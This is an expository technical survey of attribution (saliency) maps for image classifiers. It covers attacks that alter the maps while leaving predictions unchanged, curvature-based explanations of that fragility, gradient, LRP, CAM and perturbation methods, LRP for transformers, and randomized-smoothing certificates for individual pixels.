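# Certified attribution maps for neural networks: robustness, faithfulness and localisation

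## Attribution maps and why small input changes can alter them

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's prediction. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of a trailer truck "trailer truck". Images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test such classifiers, are commonly supplied at 224 by 224 pixels, so the map has 50,176 scores, one for each pixel. High scores over the cab and trailer suggest that the network based its prediction on the body of the vehicle, while high scores over the asphalt would suggest that it responds to roads, which is less desirable.

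An attribution method takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these scores as credit or blame for one prediction, divided among the features. It distinguishes them from causal effects, which are how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution scores are causal effects only under assumptions about the data that authors rarely state.

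In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods for images into three families. Backpropagation methods work back from the network's output through its layers to the pixels, usually using gradients. Activation methods weight the grids of features inside the network, typically near its final layer, by their relevance to the predicted class. Perturbation methods cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

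### The attacks

An attribution method gives a map h(x) for each image x. Some pairs of images x and x′ are too alike for a person to tell apart and have f(x) = f(x′), yet h(x) ≠ h(x′). Here f(x) = f(x′) can mean that the two images get the same label or, more strictly, nearly the same score for every class.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and required the label to stay the same. Their algorithm took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old map and the new one. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a targeted version concentrated importance in a region the attacker chose. In one example, the targeted version moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to the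 cloud above it. The attack worked on all three methods they tried: the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

Ghorbani and colleagues computed their statistics from 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and a small network called SqueezeNet. Even random noise, which moved every value up or down by 8, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and Integrated Gradients resisted them best. An appendix notes that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, only local pockets within them, so the 30% figure is less serious than it sounds and less serious than the cloud result.

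Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adopted the stricter reading and also set themselves a harder task: to reproduce an arbitrary target map t. They searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f now stands for the whole vector of outputs and the number γ sets how heavily a change in them counts. They ran this on 100 images for each of six methods, with a network called VGG-16. A picture of a dog acquired the map of a cat. In another case the target was a written message, "this explanation was manipulated", and the message duly appeared in the map. No label changed in any run, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001. Three other network architectures and a second dataset gave comparable results.

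### Curvature as the cause

The images for which a network gives exactly the same output form a surface in the space of images, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves along the surface changes the image without changing the output. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat and turns where it bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that small input changes can alter attribution maps because the output surfaces of real networks are strongly curved.

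A network with two input pixels shows how a small input change can reverse a gradient-based attribution map. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), where relu(z), a standard building block of image networks, equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. This function returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. At (0.99, 1), the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance moves to the second pixel, even though each input changed by only 0.01. The gradient changes abruptly because the contour f = 1 has a corner at (1, 1), and the two points lie on either side of it.

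Softplus is a rounded version of relu, with a parameter β that sets how tight the bend is. A larger β brings it closer to relu's sharp corner. Replacing relu with softplus in the same function gives the following values. In every row, the output is identical at the two points.

| Activation | Sharpest curvature of the contour | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
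| softplus, β = 1 | 0.7 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.6° |
| softplus, β = 100 | 71 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 50° |
| softplus, β = 1000 | 707 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) | 90° |
| relu | infinite | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general form of this for softplus networks. Between two points on the same output surface, the gradient (rescaled to length 1) changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. The curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem limits how far a map can turn, but does not show that an attacker can always turn it that far. It also covers only gradient maps, although the attacks succeeded just as well on methods that pass relevance backwards by other rules.

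Ghorbani and colleagues also give a reason why attribution maps of large images should be especially easy to alter. For a single unit with weights w, they shift every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The relative change in the gradient grows with ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For equal weights of total length 1, that sum is 1.4 with two inputs and 388 with the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image. The argument is incomplete because, with one unit, every score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The relative scores can change only where the gradient combines terms with different weights, as in the two-pixel network.

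### Defences and certificates

Smoothing the network makes attribution maps more robust, as expected if curvature is to blame. Dombrowski and colleagues computed maps on a copy of the network that used softplus, with β around 1, instead of relu. This largely recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also more robust to attacks that targeted them directly.

Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the network's curvature during training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a large enough learning rate achieves much of this reduction without a special penalty. Their sensitivity score runs from 0 to about 2. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10 while accuracy rose from 77% to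 83%. For the transformer ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Maps built from a transformer's attention weights did not reliably benefit, because their stability depends on how evenly the attention is spread, not on curvature.

In their results, switching to softplus after training gave ResNet-50 a perfect sensitivity of 0.00 but an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues soften only the copy of the network that produces the map, so the working classifier is unaffected. But a softened copy can evidently compute a different function from the classifier it is meant to explain.

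These defences are all empirical, meaning that researchers test the maps against the attacks they know. Their results can differ. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, observed that standard adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, did not produce robust maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 0.61 to 0.21 with adversarial training on ResNet-50. Both results may be right, since the networks and tests differ, but neither shows how the maps would hold up against a better attack.

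A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given kind and size can change a stated output. Levine and colleagues compare attacks and certificates using the overlap between a map's top K pixels before and after the worst possible perturbation. Finding that worst case exactly is probably intractable for modern networks. An attack finds one bad perturbation, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case overlap, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

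Size here usually means the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The step between the two points in the example, (−0.01, 0.01), has an l2 norm of 0.014. The certified radius R is the largest norm of a change that the proof covers, so the guarantee holds throughout a ball of radius R around the image. Noise that changes every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 8 steps out of 255 has an l2 norm of about 12 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change too small to notice can therefore lie far outside a certified radius of 1. Most certificates for attribution maps use randomized smoothing, which averages or takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

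### Four properties

People want four things from an attribution map: robustness, faithfulness, localisation and visual quality. A certificate of this kind directly addresses only robustness. Faithfulness is how closely the features marked important match those the model used. Localisation is the extent to which the marked pixels fall on the part of the image that contains the predicted class. Visual quality is whether a person finds the map clear and sensible.

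An attribution map can easily be robust without being faithful to the network. For example, a method that ignores the network and marks a neat disc in the middle of every image has an infinite certified radius, because no perturbation can alter its map. The disc will often land on the object, since photographers tend to centre their subjects, but the map is not faithful at all because it doesn't depend on the network.

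A faithful map can also look wrong. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer questions about a text and then gave it blank questions. It kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful map for many of those answers would give the question almost no weight, which a human reader would take for a mistake. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between plausibility and faithfulness in image models, where one training objective increased the preference for the foreground but lowered the measured fidelity of the explanations.

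### When a changed map is the right map

The main objection to this line of attack is that the network's internal reasoning may have changed between x and x′, in which case a faithful map should change too. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree that splits at its root on one feature. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, and a correct explanation has to reflect that. Ghorbani and colleagues had already conceded the point. They wrote that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images and that "it's doing what it is supposed to do", and they attributed the fragility to the network.

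Ju and colleagues tested whether small input changes can alter a model's reasoning while leaving its predicted label unchanged. Using attribution maps to detect a change of reasoning would have been circular, so they built a two-stage sentiment classifier in which an extractor picks about 20% of the words and a classifier sees only those. They then replaced words with near-synonyms, kept the predicted label fixed, and searched for versions in which the extractor picked different words. With 10% of the words altered, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no word with the original selection. With 20% altered, 50.5% did. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. The percentages do not carry over to ordinary image networks, because this model is built to make hard yes-or-no selections and they searched for the worst case.

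The objection excuses an unstable map only to the extent that the model is unstable too. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that when a map changes much more than the model does, the map's worst error in the neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the two sensitivities. Where the model is itself unstable, faithfulness and robustness do conflict, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) accepts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), however, argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. That seems right only for maps that depend on the model, which the centred disc does not.

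Both sides have a case in the two-pixel network. The gradient (1, 0) is correct at (1, 0.99), where a minute change to the second pixel does not affect the output. But someone who takes it to mean that the second pixel does not matter to the model will be wrong at an input 0.014 away. Whether the map has failed depends on how large a neighbourhood the reader had in mind.

Some researchers have responded by changing how they measure stability. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representations or in its output scores. In a toy network, they found perturbed points that kept their class but had internal representations resembling those of the other class. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists both ratios as existing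 stability metrics, along with one that divides by the change in the input.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, build the output into the definition of similar inputs. If F_y is the network's raw score for the predicted class y, an input x̃ counts as similar to x when

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Kiourti and colleagues' metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average l2 distance between the map of x and the maps of such inputs, so lower is better. They generate the inputs with a separate image generator for each x, trained on about 1,500 copies of it. They compared well-trained and badly trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. Under an older sensitivity measure, the ranking of the methods depended on the quality of the network. For example, Integrated Gradients ranked last on the well-trained photograph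 classifier and fourth most robust on the badly trained one. The new metric gave the same order throughout, which they take as a sign that it measures the attribution method rather than the network.

That inference is weak. The formula compares raw distances, so a method whose scores are small numbers will look robust on any network, and this alone could keep the order of methods the same across networks. Agarwal and colleagues used percentage changes to avoid this problem. The generator's training loss, as printed, also falls to zero once the class score has dropped by δ or more, which is the reverse of what the definition requires. Requiring similar outputs does not invalidate the older attacks, since Dombrowski and colleagues had already held the outputs nearly constant. It is a stronger objection to experiments that fixed only the label.

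Kiourti and colleagues' comparison of robustness with faithfulness is harder to dismiss. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient scored low on robustness and higher on fidelity. They leave open whether this is a general trade-off. The question matters for certificates because the averaging that makes SmoothGrad more stable closely resembles the smoothing that most of them depend on.

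## How the methods compute pixel scores

Anani and colleagues certified twelve attribution methods, of which five use backpropagation, five use activations and two use perturbations. SmoothGrad is not among them, but it builds on the simplest one. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's raw score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability, and xᵢ is one input value. A colour pixel has three input values, so the gradient methods first give three numbers per pixel, which programmers usually add together.

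### Gradient methods

The Gradient method scores each input value by the slope of the class score:

hᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. For example, if a unit outputs min(x, 1), its output rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

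Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at every ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive and otherwise replaces it with zero, which removes units that lower the class score from the calculation. The result is not the gradient of the network. As Sarpong and Commey note, two networks that compute the same function can get different guided maps.

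Input × Gradient multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value, giving hᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. For a linear function w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, each score is wᵢxᵢ and the scores add up to the output, which is not true of most other functions. Sarpong and Commey use the product f = x₁x₂ as a running example. At (1, 1) both slopes are 1, so each input gets a score of 1 and the scores total 2, but the output is 1.

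Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along a whole path. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, to represent the absence of features. The method blends the baseline into the image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies each average by the total change in that input value:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the class score a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope of f with respect to xᵢ at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) equals the sum of the scores.

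For min(x, 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The Integrated Gradients score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full output. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (½, ½). The baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1), because only the second input changes along that path. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret the map. Anani and colleagues list their settings for LRP, Occlusion and RISE, but not the baseline or the number of steps for Integrated Gradients.

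The formula for SmoothGrad is

SGᵢ(x) = E[∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here E is the average over noisy copies, and every input value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In this form the map is exactly the gradient of a smoothed function, the average of f(x + ε). Some versions average the absolute values of the slopes instead, and Sarpong and Commey point out that such a map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the two-pixel relu network, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 gives the maps (0.519, 0.481) at (1, 0.99) and (0.481, 0.519) at (0.99, 1). The map turns by about 4°, compared with 90° for the plain gradient.

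### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards from the output, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit's share of the score is called its relevance. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ and computes zⱼ as the sum of its inputs' contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule gives input i the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of Rⱼ, and the input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what bias terms and small stabilising constants absorb, and this property is called conservation.

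Anani and colleagues use three versions of this rule:

- ε-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ
- z⁺-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ
- zᴮ-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ / (Σₖ bₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where bᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

A superscript + replaces negative values with zero, and a superscript − replaces positive values with zero. The constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. The z⁺-rule ignores contributions that lower a unit's value. The zᴮ-rule is meant for pixels, whose values lie between a minimum lᵢ and a maximum hᵢ. It can give relevance to a dark pixel with a negative weight, because a brighter pixel there would have lowered the unit's value. Anani and colleagues apply the ε-rule, with ε = 0.25, to fully connected layers, the zᴮ-rule to the first convolutional layer and the z⁺-rule to the other convolutional layers.

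For the remaining layers, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) passes relevance unchanged through activation functions such as ReLU. It merges batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into the linear layers that follow them.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, feed two units, A and B. Unit A has weights 3 and −0.5, so the inputs contribute 3 and −1 and its value is 2. Unit B has weights 1 and 1.5, so the inputs contribute 1 and 3 and its value is 4. The class score is A + B = 6, which gives A a relevance of 2 and B a relevance of 4. Under the basic rule, x₁ gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 from A and 1/4 × 4 = 1 from B, for a total of 4. Input x₂ gets −1 from A and 3 from B, for a total of 2. Under the z⁺-rule, the negative contribution to A doesn't count, so A gives its whole relevance of 2 to x₁.

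| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic rule (ε = 0) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 3.61 | 1.93 | 5.54 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.40 | 2.60 | 6.00 |
| z⁺-rule | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| zᴮ-rule, inputs between 0 and 3 | 2.71 | 3.29 | 6.00 |

Some transformer versions of LRP use the γ-rule as a compromise. For a unit with a positive value, it adds to each contribution γ times its positive part, and it approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. In this example, which input ranks higher depends only on the choice of rule.

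Input × Gradient also gives (4, 2) here, since the slopes are 4 and 1. More generally, Sarpong and Commey report that LRP with the ε-rule in every layer reduces to Input × Gradient in a relu network without bias terms. Much of the difference between the LRP maps in the certification study and Input × Gradient maps therefore comes from the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules.

The z⁺-rule can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For non-negative inputs, the function relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁) equals x₂, so x₁ has no effect. At (1, 1), the basic rule correctly gives x₁ a relevance of 0 and x₂ a relevance of 1. The z⁺-rule ignores the subtracted unit and splits the other unit's relevance equally between the two inputs, so x₁ gets ½.

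### Weighting the feature maps

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location. In ResNet-18, the final stack has 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Let Aᵏ be map k and Aᵏᵤᵥ its value at location (u, v). The five activation methods all compute a weighted sum of these maps, but they use different weights. All except the original CAM then replace negative totals with zero.

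Class Activation Mapping (CAM) takes its weights from the classifier. It needs a network that reduces each final feature map Aᵏ to its mean aₖ and then applies a single linear layer, so that the class score is f = Σₖ wₖaₖ + bias. The CAM score at location (u, v) is Σₖ wₖAᵏᵤᵥ, and the mean of the map equals the class score minus the bias. ResNets have this structure. The standard VGG-11 ends in three fully connected layers, so CAM needs a modified version of it.

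The other four methods drop this requirement. In the table, g is short for gᵏᵤᵥ = ∂f/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ, the derivative of the class score with respect to one cell of map k. Sₖ is the sum of all values in map k, and f₋ₖ is the class score with map k set to zero. The last column gives each weight for a ResNet with 49 cells per map, where g equals wₖ/49 at every cell.

| Method | Weight on Aᵏᵤᵥ | The same weight in a ResNet |
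|---|---|---|
| CAM | wₖ | wₖ |
| Grad-CAM | mean of g over all locations | wₖ/49 |
| Grad-CAM++ | sum over all locations of relu(g) · g²/(2g² + g³Sₖ) | relu(wₖ)/(2 + wₖaₖ) |
| Ablation-CAM | (f − f₋ₖ)/f | wₖaₖ/f |
| Layer-CAM | relu(g) at that location | relu(wₖ)/49 |

In a ResNet, Grad-CAM is CAM divided by 49 with the negative scores removed. Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM discard every feature map that counts against the class, and Ablation-CAM gives more weight to maps that are active over much of the image. Grad-CAM++ was designed for images with several objects of the same class. The fraction in its formula comes from second and third derivatives of the exponential of the class score. Sarpong and Commey print the fraction without the factor relu(g), which the original method includes.

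Layer-CAM differs more from Grad-CAM in earlier layers, where the slope varies across each feature map. If the slope is 2 in one half of a feature map and −2 in the other, Grad-CAM averages it to 0 and the feature map contributes nothing. Layer-CAM keeps the half with the positive slope, which makes it usable at layers with finer resolution.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion slides a square window over the image, replaces the pixels under it with a fixed value such as zero, and records how far the class score falls:

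drop(p) = f(x) − f(x with window p covered).

Anani and colleagues use a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8 pixels, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 window positions on a 224 by 224 image. A pixel's score is usually the average drop over the windows that cover it. Four windows cover each pixel away from the edges. The same windows cover all the pixels in an 8 by 8 block, so these pixels get the same score.

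RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers many parts at once, at random. Anani and colleagues generate each mask on a 6 by 6 grid, keeping each cell with probability 0.1. They enlarge the grid with smooth transitions, crop it to the size of the image and multiply the image by it. After N masks m₁, …, m_N, the score of pixel i is

hᵢ(x) = [m₁ᵢ f(x⊙m₁) + m₂ᵢ f(x⊙m₂) + … + m_Nᵢ f(x⊙m_N)] / (N·p),

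where ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel, mₙᵢ is the visibility of pixel i under mask n, and p is the probability of keeping a cell. With N = 6,000 and p = 0.1 the divisor is 600, roughly the number of masks that show any given pixel. The score is thus close to the average class score over those masks. On average a mask keeps only 3.6 of the 36 cells.

The two methods therefore measure different things. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering one may hardly lower the network's score for "dog", so Occlusion can give both dogs low pixel scores. RISE shows the network about a tenth of the image at a time, so either dog can raise the "dog" score by itself and both can get high pixel scores.

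The twelve methods also differ in how much access to the network they need and how many times they run it. The table shows how much computation each method needs to produce one map at its usual layer.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Network runs per map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Input × Gradient | gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Guided Backpropagation | gradients and a changed backward step at each relu | 1 forward, 1 backward |
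| Integrated Gradients | gradients and a baseline image | 1 forward and 1 backward per step |
| LRP | a propagation rule for every type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| CAM | final feature maps, mean pooling, one linear layer | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM | feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Ablation-CAM | feature maps that the user can switch off | 1 forward per feature map |
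| Occlusion | outputs only | 730 forward |
| RISE | outputs only | 6,000 forward |

### Input layer and final layer

Activation methods normally produce a coarse map at the end of the network, while most of the others produce one score per pixel. A direct comparison would therefore reflect differences in resolution as well as differences between methods. To avoid this, Anani and colleagues compute each method's scores at both the input layer and the final layer.

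At the final layer, a method treats the feature maps as its input and explains only the last part of the network, from these maps to the class score. Input × Gradient multiplies each feature value by its gradient and adds up the results at each location. RISE hides cells of the feature maps instead of pixels, and Occlusion uses a window of 5 by 5 cells with a stride of 2. On a 7 by 7 grid this window has only four positions, so averaging the drops in class score gives at most nine different pixel scores. In a ResNet, the plain gradient just before the mean pooling is wₖ/49 at every location, so its map is uniform for any image.

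At the input layer, the only feature maps available to activation methods are the red, green and blue channels. Grad-CAM therefore computes one weight per colour for the entire image, and its map is a greyscale version of the photograph with negative values set to zero.

Anani and colleagues enlarge the final-layer maps by bilinear interpolation. A pixel that lies a fraction s of the way from left to right and t of the way from top to bottom between four neighbouring cells a, b, c and d gets the score

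(1−s)(1−t)a + s(1−t)b + (1−s)t·c + st·d,

where a and b are the upper pair and c and d the lower pair. Halfway between two cells with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.5. Enlargement adds no information: 49 numbers determine all 50,176 pixel scores, and neighbouring pixels necessarily get similar ones. It also assumes that each cell describes the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it. By the final layer, a cell may depend on pixels far outside that square.

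### From patches to a grid

ViT-B/16 has no convolutional feature maps of this kind. It cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network represents each of the 196 patches as a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a class token that gathers information for the prediction. Anani and colleagues drop the class token and arrange the patch tokens in the same grid. Each of the 768 positions in the list then gives one feature map, and they enlarge each map by a factor of 16 instead of 32. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also adapts CAM methods by using the patch tokens of the final block.

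A gradient-based map needs tokens from before the last block's attention layer. Tokens exchange information in that layer, and the standard classifier uses only the class token that leaves the block. After the layer, changes to the patch tokens can no longer affect the class score, so their gradients are all zero. Anani and colleagues describe their tokens as the final representation before classification, without giving the exact point.

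### LRP for transformers

Anani and colleagues left CAM and LRP out of their ViT-B/16 experiments, citing a lack of direct extensions. This is reasonable for CAM, because ViT-B/16 does not compute the class score from the mean of spatial maps. But several extensions already existed for LRP, and the certification accepts any attribution method as a black box.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes an early extension by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which propagates relevance backwards through attention and skip connections. The attention layer is the main difficulty. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares every query with every key, and applies a softmax function to turn the results into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output is O = AV, where A holds the attention weights and V the values. A and V both depend on the image,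 so this is a product like x₁x₂, and applying the ε-rule to each factor separately doubles the total relevance.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified a second problem in LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. When Input × Gradient passes through it, the share of relevance that survives is

1 − Var(x)/(Var(x) + ε),

where ε is a small constant inside LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is one millionth. The reason is that Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ measures the effect of scaling all the inputs together, and LayerNorm cancels exactly this effect. Ali and colleagues treat both LayerNorm's divisor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The operations become linear, and the usual LRP rule conserves relevance. The price is that queries and keys get no relevance. The map shows what the network took from each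 patch, but not what led it to attend there.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restored that missing path. Their rule for the product AV gives half of the relevance to each factor:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε).

This is the same equal split that Integrated Gradients gives for x₁x₂ with a zero baseline. For softmax they use a linear approximation around the current input. If input i is xᵢ, its softmax output is sᵢ and the outputs have relevances Rⱼ, the rule is

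R(xᵢ) = xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Softmax gives equal positive shares even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias term. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, lets this term absorb some relevance. Two older approaches strictly conserved relevance at this step. In one example with the language model LLaMA 2, their scores reached 10¹⁵ in magnitude, compared with about 4 for AttnLRP.

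The ε-rule gave noisy maps on vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues applied the γ-rule to the linear and convolutional layers outside attention. Users must tune γ for each model and dataset. With the γ-rule, Achtibat and colleagues found little difference on standard vision transformers between their softmax rule and blocking relevance at the softmax, as Ali and colleagues do.

The equal split also has a weakness, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows. It can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute the product of a, b and c as (ab)c or as a(bc). In the first case, c gets half of the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. In the second, a gets half.

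Later work has mostly extended LRP to parts of the network that AttnLRP left out. A vision transformer adds a position vector P to each patch's content vector E, and AttnLRP reports only the relevance of the content. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) assigns the position a fraction P/(P + E + ε) of the relevance at each entry, then sums the positive relevance of both parts for each patch.

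*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) covers transformers such as Swin, which merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers. AttnLRP has no rules for some of their layers, and filling the gaps with plain gradients made the total relevance either vanish or grow several times over. The faulty maps still looked normal, because even a map whose scores sum to zero has a highest-scoring pixel. *HiLRP* reduces these networks to four kinds of operation, each with one rule: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and reorderings. Merging patches needs no rule of its own, because it is a linear map applied to the joined tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to individual operations, using the graph that software already records for computing gradients.

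## How a single pixel is certified

Anani and colleagues certify all twelve methods in the same way, using only the maps that a method gives for many noisy copies of an image. They rely on randomized smoothing, in which Gaussian noise limits how fast an average or a vote over the copies can change as the image changes. This limit holds for any function, however jagged.

### How fast a vote can change

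Take any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as "the network labels this image a trailer truck" or "this pixel ranks in the top half of the map". Let p(x) be the probability of the outcome when every value of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. Then, for any perturbation δ,

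|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the classifier certificate that follows from this inequality. They credit the inequality to Levine and colleagues and to Salman, Li and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

The proof finds the worst function that fits the facts. Suppose an opponent may choose the set of images on which the outcome happens. The set must have probability p under noise around x, and the opponent wants it to have as little probability as possible under noise around x + δ. At any point z, the second noise distribution is denser than the first by the factor

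exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent should therefore fill the set with the points furthest back in that direction until their probability around x reaches p. The resulting set is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. No other set with probability p around x has a lower probability around x + δ. If a set left out some points behind the boundary and included some in front of it, the opponent could lower that probability by exchanging pieces of equal probability around x.

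Along any one direction, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the set to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. Seen from x + δ, it is closer by ‖δ‖₂. Even in the worst case, therefore,

p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives one half of the inequality, and the same argument for the opposite outcome gives the other half. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) has a shorter proof using one-dimensional noise along the direction of the perturbation. In both proofs, the number of pixels and all details of the network drop out. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) compares smoothing with networks whose architecture limits how fast their output can change. Smoothing imposes the same kind of limit by averaging, so it works on an already trained network.

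### From the inequality to a radius

With two possible outcomes, the majority stays the same as long as its probability stays above one half. By the bound above, this holds whenever Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ > 0, which means that the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, the leading class A can lose at most ‖δ‖₂/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale while the runner-up B gains at most the same amount. The gap between them closes at twice that speed, so the radius becomes

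R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

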